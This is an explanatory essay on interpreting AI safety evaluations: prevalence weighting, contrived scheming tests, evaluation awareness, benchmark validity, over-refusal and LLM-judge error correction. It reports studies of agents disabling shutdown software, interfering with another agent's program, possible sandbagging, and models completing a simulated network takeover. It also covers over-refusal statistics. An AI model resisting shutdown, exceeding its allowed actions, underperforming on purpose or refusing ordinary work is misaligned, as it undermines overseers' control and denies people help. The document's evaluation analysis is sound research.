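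Common Sense Media also found in its own test that Meta AI would engage with sexual content, which makes it less likely that the Journal's result came from how one team wrote its prompts. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would limit teenagers' accounts to PG-13 content by default, including in AI chats. Fortune's report on the announcement (2025) cites a Common Sense Media study in which more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions and half used them regularly. The study covers all companies' companions and all kinds of conversation, so it shows that teenagers commonly use AI companions, but not that they commonly use them for sexual role-play.

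### Weighting a score by how often the situation occurs

Benchmarks rarely include the usage data that was missing from this dispute. The 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 68% rely on single exchanges, 81% cover only risks defined in advance, and 79% mainly report the proportion of answers that pass or fail. The review recommends calling such a proportion an observed frequency, not a probability, because the proportion depends on which prompts the benchmark makers chose.

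The review proposes a simple correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate comes from a benchmark of harmful requests. The prevalence is the share of real messages in the same category, which the review takes from WildChat, a collection of about a million interactions with chatbots. In this data, 5.93% of messages involve sexual content, 0.79% violence or extremism, 0.14% hate or toxicity and 0.05% self-harm.

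Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 82.6% of the benchmark's sexual requests and 84.7% of its violent ones, so it looks about equally safe in both categories on the benchmark. The formula gives 0.174 × 0.0593, or about 1.03% of all messages, for sexual content, and 0.153 × 0.0079, or about 0.12%, for violence. The first estimate is more than eight times higher, almost entirely because people request sexual content more often.

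The review's table correctly gives Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model in the same family, 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence. A reader checking these values could easily swap the two columns when applying the review's formula, get 0.0090 and 0.0015, and wrongly object that the review had miscalculated.

One correct objection is that the review's method doesn't always preserve the ranking of models, contrary to the review's statement. The ranking stays the same within a single category, since every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but it can change when several categories are combined, as with two of the 20 models in the table.

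| Category | Claude 3 Opus: refused | Claude 3 Opus: estimated share of messages | Llama 3 8B: refused | Llama 3 8B: estimated share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.001% | 90.0% | 0.005% |
| Hate or toxicity | 91.0% | 0.013% | 82.2% | 0.025% |
| Sexual content | 68.8% | 1.850% | 80.2% | 1.174% |
| Violence or extremism | 82.8% | 0.136% | 79.3% | 0.164% |
| Average or total | 85.1% | 2.00% | 82.9% | 1.37% |

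Claude 3 Opus refuses more on average, but Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, has the lower total because it does better in the most common category. Accepting the objection therefore reverses the order of these two models. If anything, it strengthens the review's main point, because prevalence matters even more than the review claims.

The review acknowledges that the estimates are rough. WildChat's users may differ a great deal from teenagers on Instagram, for example. The benchmark's requests may also be more extreme than ordinary messages in the same category, many of which a model has no reason to refuse. Still, the estimate for sexual content is five to 14 times the estimate for violence in all 20 models. The ratio of the two prevalences would have to be wrong by a factor of more than five to change the order for any model.

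A rare failure can still be serious. For Claude 3 Opus, the formula gives a frequency of about one message in 90,000 for self-harm, far lower than for sexual content, but one bad answer about self-harm can lead to someone's death. The review therefore multiplies the failure rate and the prevalence by a third factor, severity. A developer who cites only the prevalence leaves out both the failure rate and severity.

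### Contrived tests for scheming

Weighting by prevalence assumes that the model would behave the same way if the test situation came up in real life. Critics of scheming research doubt this. A model schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. Researchers usually test for this by putting a model in an invented situation, such as one in which its operators are about to replace it, and looking for deception or sabotage.

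In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming to 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes. If an ape makes thousands of signs and a researcher reports only the one sequence that resembles a sentence, readers can't tell whether it was language or coincidence. A single alarming transcript has the same weakness if the testers don't say how many others they read.

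This criticism can't be put down to a developer's commercial interest, because its authors work at AISI, which runs such tests itself.

Defenders of contrived tests can answer that some of these tests are meant only to show that a behaviour is possible. That defence is adequate for a claim such as "the model can disable a monitor". It is weaker for "the model schemes", which also attributes an aim to the model, because a transcript may show what the model did without establishing its aim.

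A better answer to the complaint about anecdotes is to measure how often the behaviour occurs, as Anthropic did by replaying the Mythos 5 attack. The original attack happened on the live internet, so such behaviour is not limited to simulations.

Evaluators can also investigate a model's aims by changing one feature of a situation at a time. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of an AI agent powered by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, a Chinese model released in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, after being warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the share fell to 2%.

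DeepSeek did not immediately comment, but a developer in its position could object that the 39% came from a test with a missing instruction. That would be a fair reason to narrow the finding but not to dismiss it, since many real operators won't think to write such an instruction, and even 2% is one case in 50.

The fall to 2% also counts against the most dramatic reading, that the model was trying to survive. A model determined to survive would presumably not give up because of one sentence, but one that treats shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its work might. Fangcun's researchers favour the second explanation, writing that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". The model also seemed more fixated on its task than scheming in another test, where it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory despite instructions not to interfere.

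### When the model recognises the test

Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so its behaviour may not fully reflect normal use. The same caveat applies to many recent evaluations. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it can distort results in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it detects the test, or badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

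The charity's 6% failure rate could be a poor guide to real conversations if the assistant recognised some of the 200 conversations as tests. Suppose it recognised half of them. If it was more careful in those and failed in only 1%, it must have failed in 11% of the others, and 11% would be the better guide. If it was less careful in those and failed in 11%, the better guide would be the 1% failure rate in the others. Both cases produce the same 12 failures, so the charity would have to compare the two halves to know which had happened.

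Apollo Research ran into this problem when it tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Apollo put the model in a situation where it understood that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. According to OpenAI, the model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that this was a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the versions without the incentive to underperform.

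OpenAI treats the result as reassuring but warns against reading too much into it, which seems right. The model may have answered honestly because it suspected a test of honesty. But its scores were so close to 100% that it must also have answered nearly everything correctly in the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion. That would be strong evidence if the absence of visible signs meant that the model didn't suspect a test.

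A model's internal activity can differ between tests and ordinary use even if the model writes nothing about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on six models that used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using only the model's internal activity. At the best layer of each model, the probe rated a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the probe may partly be picking up differences in topic or style, and an internal difference doesn't necessarily affect behaviour.

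### Making tests more realistic

Evaluators can find out why a model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. AISI took ordinary jobs its staff had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and recreated them in the test environment. If a model suspects a test even when the job is routine, something about the environment must look fake, such as an odd file or a tool that responds too neatly, and the evaluator can fix it. If the model becomes suspicious only when the job is dangerous, the task is the cause.

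Some tasks may unavoidably make a model suspect that it is being tested. Many of the risks that AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to AI models. A well-informed model put in charge of such work could reasonably conclude that it is in a test.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the remaining artificiality. One is a filter that scores each step of a simulated conversation for realism and triggers a revision if the score is too low. Another replays a real user's session with an AI agent and adds the test question at the end. A third takes the opening of real user conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model write the next reply. With this third method, models suspect a test about as often as in ordinary use.

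Building tests from real conversations requires user records, which developers have and most outside evaluators don't. A developer that calls a test contrived is therefore often the only one that can run a realistic version. Meta, for instance, could have taken teenagers' chats that turned romantic, removed the identifying details and measured how often its bots went along. If a developer calls a test contrived and has the data but reports no realistic test, readers have less reason to accept that the result would have been better in real use.

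Replaying old conversations is also limited to situations that have already occurred. Evaluators would learn very little from it about how a model would behave in its first week in charge of a power station.

### Tests that are meant to be rare

Some tests deliberately use rare situations. A crash test is meant to show what happens in a crash, so a carmaker can't dismiss it by pointing out that most journeys end safely. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will accept being shut down has to stage a shutdown, even if shutdowns are rare.

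Prevalence is also a poor guide when an attacker can choose the situation. Almost no ordinary user types the exact words that defeat a model's safeguards, but once someone has published them, anyone can use them as often as they like. This also applies, to a lesser extent, to curious teenagers, who share tricks with each other.

A test can use a rare situation, but developers can reasonably object if it depends on something that could hardly happen in practice, or if it leaves the model no acceptable way to do its job. The second problem arose in AISI's cyber test, where a faulty prompt led an agent to believe that it had to go out of bounds. Evaluators can guard against this by giving the model an honest way out, and by running a version without the pressure to see whether the behaviour disappears.

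A headline such as "AI resists shutdown 39% of the time" needs the words "in tests designed to provoke it". Estimating how often this would happen in real use also requires knowing how often the test situation arises there. If, for example, it arose in one of every 100,000 tasks and agents carried out ten million tasks a month, it would arise 100 times a month. If the 39% rate also held outside the test, agents would disable their shutdown software about 39 times a month.

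## Checking whether the score measures what it names

A developer can accept the configuration and the test situations and still object that the score doesn't measure what it is named for. It might say, for example, that a low score on a bias test only shows that its model misread some tricky questions. Researchers call this a question of construct validity. Logs and transcripts can't settle it, so researchers compare the score with other scores and see whether the pattern makes sense.

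*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that few benchmarks, if any, have been checked to see whether their scores measure what they name. Many benchmark makers skip simpler checks too. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles in 2025 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

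### Comparing one test with others

Scores from tests of the same thing should agree with each other, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should agree less with scores from tests of different things, which is called discriminant validity. If two bias tests rank models in the same order, that is some evidence that they measure the same thing. But if a mathematics test also ranks the models in that order, both bias tests may be measuring general ability.

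Researchers usually express the agreement as a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports how nine models did on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, both with and without automatically generated text added to get past the models' safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on both tests. With the added text, Claude 3 Haiku fell from second place to fourth, GPT-4 Turbo fell from third to sixth, and GPT-4o mini rose from fourth to second. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.77, so the tests overlap a good deal but aren't interchangeable. Someone worried about determined attackers would prefer GPT-4o mini to Claude 3 Haiku, even though Claude 3 Haiku ranks higher on plain requests.

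Another check is to compare test results with behaviour outside testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on one of the company's tests also tended to do better in production. However, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. The test was therefore useful for comparing models but gave the wrong failure rate for some of them.

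### What 56 benchmarks have in common

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one claims to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal, and calculated how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed within and between groups. They dropped eight benchmarks from the comparison, four because the best model barely beat the middle one and four because the ranking seemed to depend on whether models followed the required answer format.

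Scores on capability benchmarks meant to measure the same concept correlated fairly consistently, but scores on safety benchmarks often did not. Among benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model near the top of one refusal benchmark could be near the bottom of another.

A developer with a poor refusal score can probably find another refusal benchmark on which its model does well, and an evaluator who wants a critical headline can probably find one on which it does badly. Both would be reporting real scores, so it helps to ask why they chose that benchmark and whether they chose it before seeing the results.

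The format of a benchmark also affects the ranking. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicts how closely two benchmarks agree. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference answer exactly, and free answers graded by another language model (an LLM judge). Format predicted agreement more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than concept did (0.138). When they distinguished only between LLM-judged benchmarks and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

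One refusal benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, and its ranking of models was closer to the rankings from other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those from refusal benchmarks in which models write their own replies. Picking "I would refuse" from a list is a different task from refusing, so a developer could fairly object to a claim about how its model talks to users if the only evidence came from multiple-choice tests.

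Desai and colleagues found a similar problem with the bias benchmarks. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed more closely than gender scores from two different benchmarks. If gender bias and racial bias are distinct properties, the two gender scores should agree more closely.

### Why weak agreement has two explanations

Weak agreement among these benchmarks may mean that some of them are bad, or that safety has many aspects. Desai and colleagues say they do not treat low correlations among safety benchmarks as evidence of poor construction.

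They compare such concepts to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. The score adds up five signs, including pulse and breathing, which need not rise and fall together. A weak correlation between two of the signs would not show that either was a bad measurement. Similarly, a model might reliably refuse to write malware but readily write insults, so a malware test and an insult test would disagree even if both were accurate.

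Reading the two benchmarks' definitions and a sample of their items can help explain why their scores disagree. If one covers malware and the other covers insults, the disagreement is unsurprising, and the mistake is calling both scores "refusal" without saying what each one covers. If both are described as covering malware and their items look alike, at least one of them is probably faulty.

A developer who says that safety benchmarks don't agree with each other is therefore right about many of them. But a poor score on one of them may still be good evidence about the narrower behaviour that its items test.

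### A bias test that tracks reasoning

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) has questions about people from different social groups. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. Its average correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.23. Similarly, they found that the fairness score on a benchmark in which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 tracked knowledge more closely than bias. This is possibly because a model that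 knows more about existing inequality predicts larger gaps between groups.

A developer could reasonably use this result to object to a low BBQ score, but the objection would not show that the model is unbiased. Suppose a model wrongly names a person in 40 of 100 questions like the one about the gym. If bad reasoning were the only cause, about half of those errors should fit the stereotype. If 36 of the 40 do, bad reasoning can't be the whole explanation. BBQ has a separate bias score for the direction of errors, which the developer could also report.

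Developers themselves usually report BBQ accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. A developer that dismisses a low score as poor evidence of bias can't consistently advertise a high score as evidence that its model is unbiased.

HELM Safety averages five benchmarks, one of which is BBQ accuracy. A model that improved by 10 points on BBQ, perhaps only because it got better at reasoning, would gain two points in the overall safety score.

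Ren and colleagues raised a broader version of this concern in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*. They found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. In 2026, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse.

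A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability. A more capable model may be safer in some respects, for instance because it recognises a disguised harmful request. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not separate out the general ability that may drive performance on many benchmarks. Still, a developer who claims that a new model is safer than the last one should show that its safety score improved by more than its gain in general ability would predict.

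### How item response theory works

To find out whether a single benchmark mixes several properties, researchers look at which models passed which items, because comparing total scores cannot show this. They use a method from educational testing called item response theory.

Suppose many models pass item A and few pass item B. If the two items measure the same property and B is just harder, nearly all the models that pass B should also pass A. If many of the models that pass B fail A, the items probably measure different things.

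Item response theory makes this comparison precise by estimating three quantities. Each model has an ability, here its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Each item has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates models of higher and lower ability. The formula is:

chance of passing = logistic function of [discrimination × (ability − difficulty)]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, the chance of passing is 50%. If its ability is one unit higher and the discrimination is 1, the chance is 73%. With a discrimination of 2, it is 88%.

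The number of dimensions in a model of this kind is the number of abilities it gives each AI system. A model with two dimensions might give each system one ability for direct requests and another for requests hidden in a story. Researchers can compare versions with different numbers of dimensions by hiding some of the answers and seeing which version predicts them better. If one ability predicts the hidden answers as well as three do, there is little reason to think that the benchmark measures more than one thing.

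### The audit of HELM Safety

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026) applies this method to HELM Safety. Its authors are at Carnegie Mellon University, Indiana University and Google. Google also funded the work and makes models that compete in such rankings, but the data and code are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

Four of HELM Safety's five datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of those four, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, and nearly every model passed nearly every item. These three datasets are saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish between the models. Saturation is common among both older and newer benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them.

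The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 0.67. The audit used the answers of 81 AI models to 398 HarmBench items. In each of five rounds, it hid a different fifth of the answers and compared how well statistical models predicted them. It scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower when a prediction gives a higher probability to what actually happened. The best one-dimensional model had a log-loss of 0.322 and a three-dimensional one had 0.258, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 72% and 77% for the true outcome. The three-dimensional model predicted better in all five rounds.

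Its three dimensions were direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model's ability on the copyright items correlated at only 0.45 with its ability on direct requests and 0.60 with its ability on longer scenarios, whereas ability on direct requests and ability on longer scenarios correlated at 0.79. A plausible reason, given in the audit, is that whether a model reproduces a song or a book depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, not only on its tendency to refuse.

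The evidence is weaker without the copyright items. In a rerun that excluded them, separating direct requests from longer scenarios reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which means the typical probability assigned to the observed results rose from about 75% to 76%. The rerun also used a simpler one-dimensional model than the best one in the main comparison, so the gap might be smaller with the better model. According to the audit, this result does not establish two distinct constructs.

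A single score also captures much of the pattern. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* fits an even simpler one-dimensional model, without discrimination, to data from the same release. About 92% of the time, this model gives a higher probability of passing to a randomly chosen hidden answer that passed than to one that failed. So the HarmBench score partly reflects an AI system's general tendency to refuse, but it also reflects other things, most clearly in the copyright items.

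The lab also marks HarmBench as saturated, contrary to the audit. The two may define saturation differently. An average score of 0.67 across 81 models leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the best models' scores could still be too close together to rank them. HarmBench could then still be used to distinguish weak models from strong ones.

These results concern HELM's version of HarmBench. HELM sends each request directly and uses its own graders, while the original version wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different grader. A developer who uses the audit to dispute a result from the original would need to show that it has the same problem.

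### Items that seem to favour one developer

The audit also tested whether HarmBench items favor one developer's models over another's. It compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar estimated refusal ability overall and checked whether they passed each item at similar rates. Psychologists call a difference in these rates differential item functioning. Because the models are matched on estimated ability, better overall scores for one developer would not count as such a difference.

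Thirteen of the 398 items showed such a difference. But when the audit matched models separately on direct requests, longer scenarios and copyright, only one item remained flagged.

Suppose a quarter of a test's items concern copyright. Developer A's models pass 88% of those and 64% of the rest, while developer B's pass 58% and 74%. Both pass 70% overall. Their equal totals make them seem equally able, so the copyright items appear to favour A and the others appear to favour B. If we compare only models with equal copyright scores, the difference on copyright items largely disappears.

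It disappears because the new comparison holds copyright ability constant, even though A's models in the example really are better at handling copyright requests. The audit likewise warns that finer matching can hide real differences between developers. Its groups were also small, with 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and models from one company often share training methods, which may have inflated the original 13.

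Even if a developer showed that all 13 items were unfair to its models, their HarmBench scores would change little. A model that had failed all 13 would gain 3.3 percentage points if the evaluator counted them as passes. Closed models averaged 0.776 on HarmBench and open models 0.507, a gap of 27 points, and the audit flagged no items in that comparison.

### Why refusing is not the same as being safe

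A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would be useless, but it would get a perfect score on any refusal test made up only of harmful requests. Refusal is still tempting to measure because it is easy to see.

Researchers test whether models refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a benchmark pairing harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. One harmless prompt asks how to "kill" a Docker process, which means stopping a program. A model that refuses because of the word "kill" fails this item, although the same caution might raise its score on a benchmark that rewards refusals.

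Desai and colleagues found that the models that did better on refusal tended to do worse on over-refusal. A developer can evidently raise a model's refusal score by making it more cautious in general, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

An average of the two scores can hide this. Suppose two invented models each answer 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

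| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 62% |
| Harmless requests answered | 62% | 98% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |
| Harmful requests answered | 2 | 38 |
| Harmless requests refused | 3,762 | 198 |

A and B have the same average, but A turns away thousands of people with ordinary questions, and B answers 19 times as many harmful requests as A. A school might choose A and a software company might choose B, but neither could make that choice from the average.

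Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusal of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and gives refusal more weight. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, explains that if the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. How well the combined index prevents this depends on the formula. With an ordinary average in which refusal counts for two thirds, a model that refused everything would still get 67 out of 100, beating a model that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 75% of harmless ones, which would get 65. A harmonic mean, which is zero if either part is zero, would put the model that refuses everything last. Publishing the two rates beside the combined score lets readers tell such models apart.

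### When refusal itself is the failure

Over-refusal tests deal with harmless requests, but Anthropic argued in November 2026 that refusal can be the wrong response even when the subject is dangerous. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says a safety evaluation should measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's example: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." A model that refused every question about suicide could get an excellent refusal score without directing anyone to help.

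In the charity's 200 conversations about self-harm, the assistant gave dangerous advice in 12. Suppose it refused to talk in another 80 and gave good support in the remaining 108. A test that counts only refusals as passes would give it a score of 40%. The charity's method, which counts only dangerous advice as a failure, gives it 94%. If both dangerous advice and refusals count as failures, it scores 54%.

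A developer would be right to object that the 40% figure is based on refusal, which isn't the right measure. But the better measure also counts 80 refusals as failures that the charity had treated as safe, so the developer would have to accept a much higher failure rate than the charity's original 6%. The 12 dangerous replies are failures under either measure.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to make this argument, because it sells a model and customers dislike needless refusals. But in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic also tells researchers applying to its $5 million grant programme to count both harm and over-refusal as failures, so the evaluations it asks for could embarrass it for either kind of failure.

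The argument applies to some requests more than others. For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends that models help with legitimate questions and withhold the details that would enable harm. A flat refusal is rarely the best answer in those areas. But a good answer to a plain request for help building a bomb is mostly a refusal. Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so refusal is a more reasonable measure there than in a test of conversations about suicide.

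Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the conversation shows an intention to target vulnerable people. Under Anthropic's criterion, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

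If one bad reply fails a whole conversation, the failure rate depends on the conversation's length. When each reply has an independent 1% chance of being bad, a model fails about 5% of five-reply conversations and 18% of 20-reply ones. A developer could reasonably object to a comparison in which its model had longer conversations than its rival's.

### What the developer can infer

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking, for any safety evaluation, what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. HELM Safety measured models' replies to five sets of prompts. The results support claims about how the models handled those prompts, but the average score across the five sets supports much less.

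A developer whose model ranks low on HELM may therefore say that the ranking does not show its model to be worse at, for example, refusing to help hackers. Three of the four refusal datasets barely separate the models, the fourth mixes refusal with memorisation, and the bias component partly tracks reasoning. According to the audit, a composite may still be good enough to rank overall safety for some purposes. But readers would have to agree that the average combines the right behaviours in the right proportions, and even then the composite would not support a claim about any one behaviour.

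The same reasoning applies to a developer at the top of the ranking. Kaiyom and colleagues wrote in 2024 that HELM Safety could not designate a model as safe, and that even the models that scored best were very likely to behave unsafely.

Doubts about the average of five benchmarks are not evidence that specific harmful answers did not occur. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, for example, both wrote an email to persuade strangers to give the sender money, after acknowledging that the request might be unethical. The developers could dispute these examples only by showing that the records were wrong or by arguing that the request was acceptable.

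Even a saturated benchmark can reveal such failures. SimpleSafetyTests, one of HELM's saturated datasets, consists of 100 obviously unsafe requests. If a model passes 94 of them, its place in the ranking means very little, because most other models do about as well. But at least one automated grader gave each of the other six replies less than full marks, and a developer who wants to defend the model should read those replies.

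## Checking the grading, the sample size and the test items

A developer who rereads its model's failed replies may find that the grader was wrong to fail some of them. It may also object that the evaluator ran too few trials or that some test items were faulty. These objections are easier to settle than most because anyone with the records can redo the count, though the new count doesn't always help the developer.

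### How a judge's mistakes change a rate

Evaluators often use an LLM judge because people can't read thousands of replies. The judge can miss harmful replies and flag harmless ones. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). The table shows its results for 10,000 replies from each of two invented models.

| | Model with a true rate of 2% | Model with a true rate of 41.2% |
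|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged | 180 | 3,708 |
| Harmful replies missed | 20 | 412 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 490 | 294 |
| Rate the judge reports | 6.7% | 40% |

For the first model, the judge's reported rate is more than three times the true rate, and 73% of the replies it flags are harmless. It wrongly flags only 5% of harmless replies, but there are 49 harmless replies for every harmful one. For the second model, the harmless replies it flags and the harmful replies it misses nearly cancel out. This judge's reported rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when the true rate is above it.

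The objection that the judge makes mistakes is therefore right about both results, but correcting for those mistakes cuts the first figure by 70% and slightly raises the second.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the figure. The judge's reported rate is made up of the harmful replies it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

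Solving this for the true rate gives:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A reported 40% becomes 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or about 41%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. To estimate the two error rates, people grade a calibration set, which is a sample of replies that the judge has also graded. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth, which assumes that the human graders agree or have a rule for settling disagreements.

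Suppose a judge with these error rates graded the charity's 200 conversations about self-harm and flagged 12. It would flag about ten even if the assistant never gave dangerous advice. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the estimated rate of dangerous advice from 6% to about 1.2%.

That estimate is uncertain because the error rates come from a sample. If the calibration set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, the margin of error that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from zero to about 7.6%. Nearly all the uncertainty from calibration comes from the harmless replies, so the charity would do best to have people grade more of those. But the charity has only 12 flags, so someone can read them all and it hardly needs a formula.

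### When the correction fails

The correction works poorly if the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. A judge that catches 60% of harmful replies and clears 50% of harmless ones is barely better than chance, and its denominator is 0.1. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate therefore moves the corrected rate by ten points. A developer who shows that the judge is this weak has a good reason to reject the rate, but not to claim that the true rate is low.

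An evaluator who compares models has to correct each model's score with the judge's error rates for that model. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge's scores gave rates of 60% and 46% for two systems that both had a true rate of 50%. Correcting each figure with the judge's error rates for that system brings both to 50%. Using the judge's error rates for the first system on both figures puts the second system at 27%, which widens the false gap.

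A judge may well make different mistakes on different models. The studies that Ulurmak and Kurban surveyed include evidence that judges favour their own answers, which is called self-preference. A developer can fairly ask for a separate calibration set if a rival's model graded both companies' products.

Evaluators sometimes defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with experts, but this figure can mislead when harmful replies are rare. In the 2% example, the judge is right about 94.9% of replies, while a useless judge that marks everything harmless is right about 98%. Readers need the two error rates separately, measured on replies like those in the test.

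The corrected rate also depends on which replies people reread when they check the judge. If the true rate is 2%, rereading all 670 flagged replies would lower the reported rate from 6.7% to 1.8%, close to the true rate. If the true rate is 41.2%, rereading only the flagged replies would lower the reported rate from 40% to 37%, further from the true rate, because nobody would reread the 412 harmful replies the judge missed.

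### What ten runs can show

AISI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks that it asks AI models to take over, are expensive to run, so the samples are small. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

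Ten runs of each version are too few to show that the success rate doubled. By the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate margins of error for small samples, the 95% interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 runs and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the two versions are alike, so it is better to test the difference directly. If both versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 runs would be split between them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%.

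A developer could therefore object to a headline such as "New version twice as good at hacking". The newer version is still likely to be better, because it also completed a second range that no model had completed before. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger "April" version that went to partner organisations, although it cites AISI's tests as part of its evidence.

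The ranking of different companies' models is even less certain. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later report gives 3 of 10. Mythos Preview originally completed it in 3 of 10, so it was either one success ahead of GPT-5.5 or level with it, and neither company could base a claim of superiority on either result.

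The small sample does not weaken the claim that these models can complete the attack. Even if Mythos Preview's true success rate was only 11%, the lower end of the interval, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once.

The same calculation applies to reassuring results that developers cite. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 28%.

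### Getting more from a small sample

Counting only completed attacks discards information, because a run that stops at step 31 and a run that stops at step 2 both count as failures. AISI also reports that the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. If AISI published the number of steps completed in every run, readers could compare the two versions more precisely without any more test runs. The steps may differ greatly in difficulty, though, so an average of 24 is not necessarily a small improvement on 22.

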